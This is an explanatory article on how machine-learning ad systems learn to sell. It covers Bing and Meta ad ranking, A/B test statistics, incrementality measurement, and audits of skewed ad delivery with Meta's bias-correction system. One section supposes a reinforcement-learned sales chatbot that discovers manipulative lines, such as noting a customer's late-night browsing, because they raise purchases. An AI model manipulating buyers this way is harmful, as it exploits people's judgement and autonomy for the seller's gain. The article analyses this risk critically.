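# How AI systems learn to sell, and whether what they learn can be explained

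## What it means for a machine to learn to sell

Machine learning is a way of building software in which engineers collect records of past cases and let a program find rules that fit them, instead of writing the rules themselves. Much of online selling now uses it. Advertising platforms use machine learning to decide who sees which advertisement within the audience the advertiser has allowed, a choice the industry calls ad delivery. Other systems write the advertisements or chat with customers about what to buy. All of them improve by learning from records of how people respond.

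A good shopkeeper watches her customers and rearranges the window accordingly, and she can usually say what she has noticed. A machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them, and nobody can identify a sales technique just by looking at those numbers.

### The learning loop

The process has four steps, and the last leads back to the first.

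1. The system shows somebody something: an ad, a price, a sentence in a chat.
2. It records the response, which may be a click, a purchase or nothing at all.
3. Engineers, or more often an automatic routine, fit a model to the records. Fitting means adjusting the model's numbers until its predictions come as close as possible to what people did.
4. The system uses the model to choose what to show next.

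*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes such a loop in the ad system of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. When somebody types a query, a model estimates how likely that person is to click on each eligible ad in a given place on the page. The system multiplies that probability by the advertiser's bid, the most the advertiser will pay for a click, and arranges the ads to make the total of these products as large as possible. An ad with a bid of $1.50 and a 5 percent chance of a click scores 7.5 cents, so it goes ahead of an ad with a bid of $2.00 and a 3 percent chance, which scores 6 cents.

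The model's estimates help determine which ads people see, and people can only click on ads they see. If the estimate for an ad is too low, the ad seldom appears, so there are few new records to correct the mistake. Engineers can show some ads partly to learn how they perform, though this loses some clicks in the short term.

What a system learns depends heavily on its objective, the number its builders set it to increase. This may be the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times the ad appeared, or the number of conversions, the actions the advertiser wants, usually purchases, sign-ups or app installations. Clicks are convenient to learn from because they are plentiful and arrive within seconds, but they only roughly indicate sales. Bottou and colleagues mention advertisers whose deceptive ads drew many clicks and sent people to spam sites. They also warn that a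 page full of irrelevant ads can teach users to ignore all ads. Ad auctions therefore came to include terms for relevance and user satisfaction alongside the expected payment.

A purchase that follows an ad may not have been caused by it. Someone who searches for a particular shoe by name was probably going to buy it anyway, but an ad at the top of the page will seem to have sold it. Advertisers want to know the ad's incremental effect, the purchases that happened because of it. The standard way to measure this is a randomised test, or A/B test, which assigns people to versions by chance (one version may be no ad at all) and compares the results. Random assignment makes large groups similar in what people already intended to buy, so a difference in their purchases is hard to attribute to anything but the ad.

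### Two shoe ads

Suppose a shop shows each of two ads for the same shoe 1,000 times, to randomly chosen people. The first ad gets 30 clicks and the second gets 36. The second ad appears to be better, because its click-through rate is 3.6 percent and the first ad's is 3.0 percent, a difference of 0.6 percentage points, or a fifth of the first ad's rate.

To see whether it is one, the shop needs the standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the shop ran the same test again and again. For two click-through rates it is

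√(0.030 × 0.970 / 1,000 + 0.036 × 0.964 / 1,000) ≈ 0.008,

or about 0.8 percentage points. The gap is smaller than its own standard error. If the two ads were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, in about 45 tests out of 100. By the usual 95 percent standard the data fit anything from a lead of one point for the first ad to a lead of 2.2 points for the second. The shop has learned nothing about which ad to run.

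Suppose instead that each ad appears 100,000 times and they get 3,000 and 3,600 clicks. The rates and the gap are the same, but the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of showings, so it has fallen to 0.08 points. The gap is now more than seven times the standard error, a result that chance would produce less than once in a trillion tests.

The smallest useful test lies somewhere between those sizes. To catch a true gap of 0.6 points four times out of five, while accepting a false alarm one time in twenty, the shop needs roughly 14,000 showings of each ad. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, according to *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024), so detecting half the gap takes about four times as many showings. A test that is too small will miss a real improvement even if the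 analysis is otherwise correct, and Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, warn of the misinformed and costly decisions that follow.

A shop whose website has 200 visitors a day would need 140 days to reach 28,000 showings, and by then the shoe may be out of season. A platform that shows a million ads a day would need about 40 minutes. The platform can also answer questions that the shop has too few visitors to answer, such as whether the second ad does better among runners but worse among people who buy shoes for the office. Each group needs its own 28,000 showings, so a hundred groups need 2.8 million.

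Large companies face this constraint too. The tests at Bing that Bottou and colleagues describe typically took a couple of months each, and the traffic available for them was limited. This is one reason engineers also want methods that learn from ordinary records, even though those records can be misleading.

### Copying sellers and optimising against buyers

The Bing system picks among ads that people have written. A large language model can write new ones and hold a conversation. Engineers train it on a large amount of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It produces sentences by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, that a model with only this first stage just continues whatever text it receives.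 Its builders train it further to make it answer questions or sell shoes.

One way to train a model to sell is by imitation. The builders collect examples of what they want, such as transcripts of good salespeople at work, and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce those words in those situations. They correct it token by token, always toward the token in the example.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a reward, a number that rates what it did, and needs no examples to copy. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random. It earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Over many rounds, the actions that led to points become more frequent, until the thermostat reliably heats a cold room and keeps the heater off in a warm one.

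Sentences don't come with scores, so builders of language models often train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well an output will do. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores each as a whole, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. A seller can train the reward model on clicks or purchases instead of stated preferences, so that it predicts what sells.

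People describe both imitation training on sales transcripts and reinforcement learning on clicks or purchases as training on human behaviour. Imitation training teaches the system to copy what sellers do, but reinforcement learning adjusts the system according to how buyers respond, so the data in that case come from the people the system is being trained to persuade.

Take a chat system that sells shoes, and suppose that customers buy more when it mentions that they have been looking at the same pair late at night. If no salesperson in the transcripts ever said such a thing, a model that copies the transcripts will rarely say it. Under reinforcement learning the model has only to produce the sentence now and then by accident. If sales follow, training makes the sentence more common, whether or not any human seller has ever tried it. Copying keeps the system near moves that people already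 use, and optimising gives it no reason to stay there. (Copying is no guarantee of decency, since sales transcripts can contain plenty of pressure and exaggeration. But these are familiar tricks, and buyers have had some practice with them.)

The same contrast appears in the wider debate about artificial intelligence. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that AI systems will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience, whereas earlier systems learned from human examples. This forecast is about AI in general and does not settle how far a sales system will depart from human practice.

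In practice the separation is less clean. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning for language models starts from a model that already has the habits of human text, and that builders usually add a penalty for drifting away from it. What they maximise is then roughly

reward − β × distance from the starting model,

where β is a number of their choosing. A large β keeps the system close to how it wrote before, and a small one gives it more room to chase the reward. The distance concerns how likely the model is to produce various sentences. It does not measure whether a customer would object to them, and a modest change in wording can be a large change in tactics.

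### Three things an explanation can be

When a customer or regulator asks why a system did something, there are three kinds of answer, and a good answer of one kind may be useless as another.

An explanation of the computation describes how the model's internal parts produced an output. Suppose an engineer finds a quantity inside a click-prediction model that rises when a person has looked at running shoes several times in a week. If she sets it to zero and the predicted chance of a click falls from 3.6 to 3.0 percent, she has learned that the quantity contributes to the prediction.

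To explain a decision is to say why one thing happened to one person, such as why this woman saw this ad or why the chat system told her this sentence. Facebook offers something close to this in a tool called "Why am I seeing this ad?". Pavón (2023), writing for Facebook's owner Meta in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency*, says the tool groups a user's activity into topics, such as having visited a sports website, that may have informed the models behind the ad. A list of possible influences doesn't show which one made the difference. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising*, explain why Meta's engineers found the tool hard to build. The models use very complex inputs and make "nonintuitive connections between user activity and ads", the ad system chains several models together, and the explanation has to appear within a second or two.

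A description of a strategy is a general statement of what the system has learned, good enough to predict its behaviour or its success in new cases. An example, if it were true, would be "Ads that name a price beat ads that name a feature, except among repeat customers." Researchers can test such a statement by giving it to someone who has never seen the model and asking her to pick the winners among ads that nobody has seen before. A shopkeeper gives this kind of explanation when she explains her window display. Another seller could use the strategy she describes, and a consumer could learn to watch for it.

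The engineer who traced the running-shoe quantity may still be unable to predict which of two new ads will win. The Facebook user may find out that a sports website played a part but learn nothing about how the system treats people in general. A description of a strategy can help people predict what a model will do, even if how the model works internally remains unclear. It may also be the hardest of the three to get, since a model's skill may consist of thousands of small regularities that can't be summarized in a short sentence.

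### Persuasion, manipulation and autonomy

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses "persuasion" to mean influence that offers people reasons they can evaluate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any influence directed at changing beliefs or behaviour. It calls the reason-giving kind "rational persuasion" and counts manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion.

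Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Susser and colleagues say that it must be hidden, but *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss and are still commonly counted as manipulation. A countdown clock beside a pair of shoes is in plain view, so whether it counts as manipulation can depend on the definition. Susser and colleagues also require that the influence be intentional, which is hard to apply to a system that found a technique by trial and error without anyone intending it to.

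Autonomy is a person's capacity to form aims and act on them for reasons she would accept as her own. Philosophers disagree about how much reflection that takes and whether ordinary advertising threatens autonomy.

A system that serves people for months may also change what they want, an effect called induced preference shift. For example, a man who came to a website for one pair of running shoes may want a new pair every season after a year of its recommendations. The system may have discovered this preference or created it, and his clicks would look much the same in either case.

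## Meta's advertising system: predicting who will click and buy

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns nearly all its money from a learning loop much like Bing's. Ads brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion in revenue between April and June 2026, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Meta (2026) told investors that 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day that September.

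People scrolling through Instagram usually haven't said what they want, as they would by typing "running shoes" into a search engine, so Meta has to guess from what they did before. Its models have grown enormously and have come to depend on long records of each person's behaviour.

### From tens of millions of ads to one

A woman opens Instagram and scrolls to a place where an ad can go. Meta's system has less than a second to fill it.

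Tens of millions of ads are candidates, far too many to run through a large model in that time. The first stage, retrieval, cuts them to a few thousand. Meta's retrieval system, Andromeda, which the company described in December 2024, sorts ads into groups and subgroups. A neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, scores the groups for this woman, then scores the contents of only the most promising ones. In an invented example, 27 million ads sit in 300 groups, each with 300 subgroups of 300 ads. If the network keeps the best 10 groups and then the best 20 subgroups, it computes 300 + 3,000 + 6,000 = 9,300 scores instead of 27 million.

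The shortcut can miss well-suited ads, because no ad in a discarded group can appear. Engineers track this loss with recall, the share of the ads worth finding that retrieval finds. Meta reports that Andromeda raised recall by 6 percent, and ad quality by 8 percent in some unnamed segments. Andromeda uses learned predictions more than the older retrieval system, which relied on many handwritten rules.

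In the second stage, ranking, larger models estimate how likely the woman is to do what each remaining advertiser wants. A shop that asks Meta for purchases gets a different estimate from one that asks for clicks, even if the two ads are identical.

An auction then picks the winner. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* reports Meta's account of it: the system combines the advertiser's bid, the likelihood that the user will respond and the quality of the ad into a "total value", and it does so billions of times a day. Power Digital, a marketing agency, writes the formula as

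total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality.

Suppose one shop bids $30 for a purchase, and the model estimates a 0.4 percent chance that the woman will buy from it. The first part of the shop's score is $30 × 0.004 = $0.12. A second shop bids $12, but the model estimates a 1.2 percent chance that she will buy there, which gives $12 × 0.012 = $0.144. If the two ads are equal in quality, the second shop wins despite its lower bid. If the first shop's quality term were three cents higher than the second's, the first shop would win.

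The estimates have to be accurate as well as correctly ranked. The second shop should win only if her true chance of buying there is above 1.0 percent. If it is really 0.9 percent, showing her the ad is worth only 10.8 cents to that shop, and the auction has picked the wrong ad because the estimate was off by three purchases per thousand showings.

Meta shows the woman the winning ad and records what she does. Usually she does nothing. If she buys the shoes on the shop's own website, Meta finds out when the shop reports the sale, often through tracking software that Meta supplies. Meta then uses these records to train its models, and Meta (2025) says it refreshes its largest ad models continuously.

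### From decision trees to a trillion parameters

The estimated action rate once came from a model that an engineer could partly interpret. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2014) describes a predictor in two parts. The first was a collection of decision trees. Each tree was a short series of questions, such as (to make one up) whether the user had clicked on a shoe ad in the past week, and the answers led to one of the tree's end points. The second part, a logistic regression, had a weight for every end point. It added up the weights for the end points reached and turned the total, s, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A total of −3.3 gives a 3.6 percent chance of a click, and an extra weight of 0.2 raises that to 4.3 percent. The combination did over 3 percent better than either part alone. Nobody could understand the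 whole model at once, but an engineer could look up any weight and see which questions led to it.

*Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019), also from Facebook, describes a neural network that assigns an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training, to every item in a category, such as every page a person might follow. To measure how well two embeddings match, the model multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. A person with the embedding (0.9, −0.2) and a shoe ad with (0.8, 0.1) score 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70, while the same person and a loan ad with (−0.3, 0.9) score −0.45. Further layers turn many such scores into a probability. Real embeddings are much longer, and no engineer decides what any entry stands for. One entry might track an interest in sport, or some mixture of age, income and time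 of day that has no name.

Embeddings make up most of today's models. Meta's central model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), has trillions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, in its embeddings and billions elsewhere, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). Meta trains GEM on several thousand graphics processors, and the computation used for training quadrupled in the year to August 2026.

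According to Meta, GEM is mainly used to train hundreds of smaller models that serve users directly. In one method, distillation, a smaller model learns to match GEM's predictions as well as the recorded outcomes. The predictions help because purchases are rare. Almost every showing of an ad is recorded as "did not buy", but a predicted 1.2 percent chance of buying distinguishes a likely customer from an unlikely one. GEM's predictions can become outdated, so another component adjusts them to recent outcomes before the smaller model learns from them. GEM also learns across apps, so what people do with video ads on Instagram can affect which ads appear on Facebook. Meta credits GEM with 5 percent more conversions on Instagram and 3 percent more in Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of 2025.

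Engineers used to decide in advance which facts about a person's history to count. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a two-stage replacement that finds useful combinations of facts by itself. First, an offline model processes thousands of the woman's past views, clicks and purchases in order and condenses them into an embedding, which Meta stores. This model doesn't use any information about the ads, so the same summary works for all of them. When she opens the app, a faster model combines the summary with her latest activity and weighs her past actions against the ad in question. Meta found that a mixed history of views, clicks and purchases predicts better than a history of just one kind of action.

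These models improve by a roughly constant amount each time Meta multiplies the computation by a given factor, and Meta sees no sign of the improvement levelling off. *LLaTTE* (2026), the technical paper on the design, reports that larger models benefit from their extra size only if they have information about content, beyond records of who responded to what. It also reports a 4.3 percent rise in conversions on Facebook's feed and Reels, its short videos.

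Large models take longer to run, but Meta has to choose an ad quickly. Its solution is the Adaptive Ranking Model, which it launched on Instagram in the last quarter of 2025. The model has about a trillion parameters, and Meta says it responds in roughly a tenth of a second. Older models processed each pair of person and ad separately, so with 2,000 candidate ads they processed the person's history 2,000 times. The new model processes that history once and reuses the result for every ad. It also adjusts the complexity of the model to suit each request.

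Meta says that the Adaptive Ranking Model has raised conversions by 3 percent and the click-through rate by 5 percent "for targeted users". It doesn't define that phrase, and the average gain across Instagram may be smaller. A 5 percent gain would lift a click-through rate of 3.0 percent to 3.15 percent. That increase is worth a lot of money to Meta, but the shoe shop in the earlier example would need to show each version about 208,000 times to detect it reliably, and few shops have that much traffic.

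By July 2026 Meta had begun to change retrieval again. Its Generative Recommender uses large language models to predict the best ad from ad content and a person's preferences together, instead of scoring every possible ad individually. Meta told investors that a first generative model was already in use for retrieval. It also said that newer models of users, combined with GEM and processing histories in sequence, had produced 8.3 percent more ad clicks and 15.7 percent more conversions on Facebook. Adding up all these percentages would be a mistake because the announcements overlap. They are also Meta's own figures, and neither the engineering posts nor the investor call gave a margin of error or described the test.

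### What goes into the predictions

Meta lists age, location, the format and content of ads, and records of what people do with both ads and ordinary posts as data for its advertising system. For example, a person who never clicks on ads still supplies data by watching a video about running. According to Meta, a language model now processes every public Reel and feed post on Instagram and records features such as topic and tone, which the company can pass to its ranking and recommendation systems.

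Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would also use what people say to Meta AI, its chat assistant, to personalise posts and ads. It gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. The initial launch excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or political views to choose ads. These subjects may be hard to separate from others in practice, since a runner who asks about shoes may well mention her bad knee.

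A chat with Meta's assistant can reveal much more than a click. When a woman clicks on a shoe ad, Meta has to infer why, but in a chat she may explain that she has signed up for her first marathon and can't spend more than $100. Meta reported in July 2026 that the number of people using the assistant each day rose 60 percent after the company rebuilt it around a new language model. In the same quarter, Meta introduced an incognito mode for conversations that it says even Meta cannot see.

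### How much of a campaign runs itself

Advertisers on Facebook used to choose the audience, divide the budget among groups of people and write each ad. Meta's Advantage+ tools now do most of this. They can find the audience, adjust bids, move money between ads and choose where on Meta's apps the ads appear. PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* reported that Meta finished extending a simplified set-up to campaigns that collect sales leads in the third quarter of 2025, so campaigns for sales, app installations and leads could all run automatically from the start.

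The end-to-end version of Advantage+ was bringing in more than $75 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta. Meta's total ad revenue that quarter was equivalent to about $238 billion a year. If Meta calculates both figures the same way, the end-to-end version accounts for a little under a third of its ad revenue. Other advertisers may automate only some of the steps.

Meta's tools also make the ads. AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained on clicks, writes ad text. In late 2024 Meta counted more than a million advertisers who had used its generative tools to produce over 15 million ads in a month. By July 2026 more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of these tools. Another Meta tool uses the results of past ads to help advertisers decide what to make next, and the company is building links to advertising agencies' software, so people still have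 a part in much of this work.

The automation can continue after the click. By that summer, more than a million businesses a week were using Meta's Business Agents to answer customers or complete sales in chat. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors he expects the company to charge for more of these products only when they achieve results for the business, as it does with its ad system.

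An advertiser who uses the full set still decides what to sell, how much to spend and what counts as a result. The choice of result matters more than before, because the automated choices of audience, bid and budget are all made to achieve it. If the advertiser chooses clicks, the ads may reach many people who tend to click, whether or not they buy.

### Predicting a purchase and causing one

Asking for purchases fixes that problem but leaves another. The estimated action rate is the chance that a person will buy if she sees the ad. The ad's incremental effect is that chance minus the chance that she would buy without seeing it. Ranking people by one measure can give the opposite order from ranking them by the other. The following numbers are invented.

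| Per 1,000 people | Purchases with the ad | Purchases without it | Purchases the ad causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Newcomers | 10 | 4 | 6 |

With the same bid and quality, the ad's bid times its estimated action rate is five times higher for a regular customer than for a newcomer. But showing the ad to the newcomer benefits the shop six times as much. A system that ranks by predicted purchases will tend to spend the shop's ad budget on customers the shop already had.

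Engineers could try to predict the difference an ad makes instead, but no record contains it, because each person either saw the ad or didn't. A randomised test can only compare groups, and purchases are so rare that the groups must be large. Detecting a rise in the purchase rate from 0.4 to 0.5 percent four times out of five takes about 70,000 people in each group, and the result is one average for the whole campaign. Since 2025 Meta has offered a setting called incremental attribution, which directs ads toward purchases that its models estimate the ad would cause, but those estimates also need checking against experiments.

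*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) tested whether ordinary records can replace an experiment if researchers compare people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't. It used 15 randomised tests at Facebook, with 500 million observations. Facebook had withheld each campaign from a control group, so the researchers knew its effect and could check the estimates from the records against it. Those estimates were often wrong, even when they were adjusted using detailed data on demographics and behaviour.

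Detailed user data did not close the gap between estimated and measured ad effects in *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023). The study used 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user, more than an advertiser could normally obtain. For outcomes close to a purchase, the typical (median) increase from a campaign was 5 percent in the randomised tests, but 24 percent when estimated with a modern machine-learning method and 64 percent with a method that matched similar users.

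The ad system itself causes much of the difficulty in measuring an ad's effect. It shows the ad to people who seem likely to buy, based on signals that change from moment to moment, so the people who see it already differ from those who don't. An analyst has to correct for that difference, which can be harder when the system predicts better.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes an extreme case at eBay, the online marketplace, which was paying search engines to show its ads to people who had typed the word "eBay". When eBay stopped these ads on two search engines, 99.5 percent of the lost clicks came back through the free links on the same page. The researchers then tested ads on searches that didn't name the company, such as those for a product, by switching the ads off in randomly chosen parts of the United States. These ads did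 influence new and infrequent customers, but most of the money was spent on frequent customers who would have bought anyway, and on average eBay lost money on the ads.

eBay was already famous, and most of its visitors could find it without help. A new shoe shop has fewer customers to pay for twice, and the randomised tests at Facebook show that many campaigns there do raise sales. The eBay result is good evidence against trusting clicks as a measure of what advertising achieves, but weaker evidence about what a small shop should spend.

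The same doubt applies to Meta's reported gains. If Meta used its old and new models to choose ads for randomly assigned groups of users and counted every purchase each group made, 3 percent more conversions means 3 percent more buying. If it counted only purchases that followed an ad, some of the gain may come from better guesses about who was going to buy anyway. It isn't clear from the announcements which method Meta used. Meta does say that Underneat, an Indian clothing brand, saw a 13 percent "incremental lift" in purchases after adopting Advantage+, and that term usually refers to an effect measured by experiment. But Underneat is a single business, and Meta chose the example.

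### Who can get an explanation

Only Meta's engineers have access to the models, so only they can study how the models make predictions. They have mostly published findings about which data and designs improve accuracy. For example, they found that mixed histories predict better than uniform ones, which is useful to an engineer but doesn't help a shopkeeper decide what to display.

In principle, they could also explain a single decision, but they would need to examine more than one model. To find out why the woman saw the shoe ad, an engineer would need the state of the retrieval system, the stored summary of the woman's history, the competing bids and the ranking model as it was at that moment. The engineer could then change one input and rerun the selection. Because Meta retrains its models continuously, the same test might give a different answer a week later.

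None of Meta's engineering posts describes what the system has learned about selling, though such a description would be more valuable to most people outside the company. Training doesn't require one, because engineers judge the models by how closely the predicted probabilities match what people do, and a model can get better at that without anyone learning a rule about selling.

Advertisers can't inspect the computation, and Meta doesn't tell them why a particular person saw their ad. They can see results and run randomised tests. A shop that repeatedly tests ads with a price against ads with a feature may be able to describe a strategy that works for its own customers. Full automation makes this harder because the audience, the placement and the ad may all change together, so the shop can't tell how much each one contributed to the results. It may not even know which kinds of people its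 ads reach.

The woman on Instagram gets only the list of possible influences in the "Why am I seeing this ad?" tool. She can't test one by removing it from her record and asking Meta to choose again. She also can't find out whether the ad was likely to change what she bought, because a prediction that she will buy the shoes doesn't show whether she would have bought them without the ad.

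## Audits of ad delivery: advertisers who cannot tell who will see their ads

An employer who wants everybody to hear about a job can buy a Facebook ad without limiting it by age, gender or interests. Facebook still decides who sees it. Outside researchers know no more than the employer about the predictions behind that choice, but they can audit ad delivery by buying ads themselves, changing one thing at a time and comparing the audiences.

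Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran such an audit in *Discrimination through optimization*, spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. They found that ads with identical targeting and budgets could reach very different people, and some of their tests help identify the cause.

### The lumber, cashier and taxi ads

The researchers advertised eleven kinds of jobs, from janitor to artificial intelligence developer, and linked each ad to real job listings. They made five versions of the ad for each job, with a photograph of a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or a scene without people. They ran all the ads for the same 24 hours, with the same budget and target audience, and asked Facebook to optimize each one for clicks.

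In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an 85 percent female audience, and ads for taxi companies reached a 75 percent Black audience. The ads differed only in their content and the pages they linked to. They ran at the same time and competed for the same people, so different levels of competition can't explain these gaps.

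The figures for gender come from Facebook's reports to advertisers. Those reports leave out race, so the researchers built their audience from North Carolina's voter records, which include it. They took white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, then used each viewer's region as a stand-in for race. They did not repeat the job ads with the regions swapped. If people around Charlotte, where many of the Black voters in the audience lived, were more interested in taxi work, some of the apparent racial gap would be a regional one. The housing ads in the same study don't have this weakness, because the researchers ran each one twice and swapped the regions. The audience for those ads still ranged from about 51 percent Black to more than 72 percent, depending on the property advertised.

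The study doesn't show how lumber or housing ads are delivered in general, since other advertisers use other words and pictures. Ali and colleagues also distinguish skew, which they measured, from discrimination, which is partly a question of law. Few people would object if an ad for country music reached mostly country fans. A job ad that hardly reaches women is more serious. A woman could see a lumber company's ad in a newspaper by buying a copy, but on Facebook she has no easy way to discover that she is missing it.

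Audiences can also skew when the ads are identical. When the researchers ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the audience went from more than 55 percent men at the lowest budgets to less than 45 percent at the highest. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an ad with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them. A small employer may therefore reach proportionally fewer women than a large one with the same ad.

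### Images that only software could see

To find out which part of an ad most affects who sees it, the researchers took an ad for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics and removed the text, headline and picture from both. With only the web links left, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48 percent male and the cosmetics ad's was 40 percent male. Restoring the words made little difference. With the pictures restored, the audiences were 91 percent male for bodybuilding and 5 percent male for cosmetics.

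Two observations count against the explanation that Facebook learned from men's clicks to show them the bodybuilding picture. The skew was there from the start of the campaign, before many people could have responded. And when the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click-through rates had not changed significantly.

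For a more direct test, the researchers chose five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made a copy of each that was 98 percent transparent. The copies looked like blank squares on Facebook's white background, but the files still contained the image data. The researchers ran ads with the visible pictures, the nearly invisible copies and five truly blank images, keeping the text and link the same.

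Among all adult Facebook users in the United States, about 58 percent of the people reached by the invisible "male" pictures were men, compared with about 44 percent for the invisible "female" pictures. In a smaller audience, the figures were 43 and 39 percent. In both cases, the invisible pictures reached much the same mix of people as the visible ones.

Viewers could not see the pictures, so they could not have caused this difference by reacting to them. The advertiser had not caused it by targeting either. The skew must have come from Facebook's own software, which analysed the images and used the result to choose an audience. That software probably learned its associations from how men and women had responded to earlier ads, so human behaviour may still be the original source. The test doesn't show what the software recognised in the images, which could have been dumbbells, a man's face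 or a feature that no person would think to name.

This also means that restricting advertisers' targeting options will not remove the skew. In March 2019, Facebook agreed to stop letting housing, job and credit advertisers target by age, gender or ZIP code. Such limits push advertisers toward larger audiences, and in the image test the gap was wider in the larger audience, where Facebook had more people to choose from.

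### A settlement that adjusts the audience

The U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development had charged Facebook with housing discrimination that same month. According to Ali and colleagues, Facebook replied that the agency had "no evidence" that its delivery system played a part. The case ended three years later with the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). Meta denied any wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. Its ads now earn about that much in 15 seconds. Meta also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the audience for each housing ad more closely match the people eligible to see it. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told the investigative news outlet ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias was "a question of will" and had never been one of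 feasibility.

The system works by comparing two sets of proportions. The first is each group's share of all the ads that Meta recently showed to people eligible for the housing ad. (People who use Meta's apps a lot therefore count for more.) The second is the group's share of the showings of the housing ad itself. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|.

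If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 percent, but 40 percent of the showings go to men and 60 percent to women, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. To remove the gap, one showing in ten would have to move from women to men. Meta makes the same calculation for race, with four groups. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

To close a gap, VRS changes the bid in the auction for a particular viewer. Suppose a landlord's ad has a bid of $10 and a 1 percent chance of a click, so it scores 10 cents before the quality term. A rival ad of equal quality scores 11 cents and would win. If VRS multiplies the landlord's bid by 1.2, the landlord's ad scores 12 cents and wins. VRS can also lower the bid for a viewer from a group that has already had more than its share.

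*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how a machine-learning module in VRS chooses whether to raise or lower bids. The module receives the latest variance and an embedding that summarises the viewer, but not the viewer's gender or race, so in effect it must rely on patterns in the embedding that correlate with them. VRS can therefore correct the result of Meta's predictions without anyone having to know why they favoured one group. The advertiser never learns what VRS did to its bids.

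The settlement set targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays below a threshold. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked compliance, reported these results for May to August 2024 in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Housing ads with more than 1,000 showings | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
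| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met its targets in all five published reports, though sometimes narrowly. Guidehouse reported that in late 2023, 81.3 percent of ads shown at least 300 times met the 10 percent limit for race, against a target of 80.1 percent.

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. It also tested the calculation process with artificial data and found, for instance, that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning a user to a racial group. It considered the confidence threshold Meta chose reasonable. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and received no information about costs.

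### What the system did to real ads

Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of ads. The two ads in each pair were identical, except that one was labelled as a housing ad, which turned on VRS. The ads were for things such as a hair product, golf, college courses and insurance, because Meta might have rejected an unlabelled ad for actual housing. Each ad had a budget of $20 over 24 hours.

Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs that measured it, so the skew of 2019 had persisted. With VRS, it fell below 10 percent in every pair. The researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline from the average audience of their own VRS ads, which may make the system look somewhat better than it is. But ads for very different products could only have ended up so close to a single average if VRS was making their audiences more alike. There was less variance by gender to reduce, since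 it was below 5 percent in 15 of 18 pairs even without VRS.

VRS narrowed the gap, but its ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12 percent. The hair-product ad tended to reach Black users and women, and in four of six comparisons VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups.

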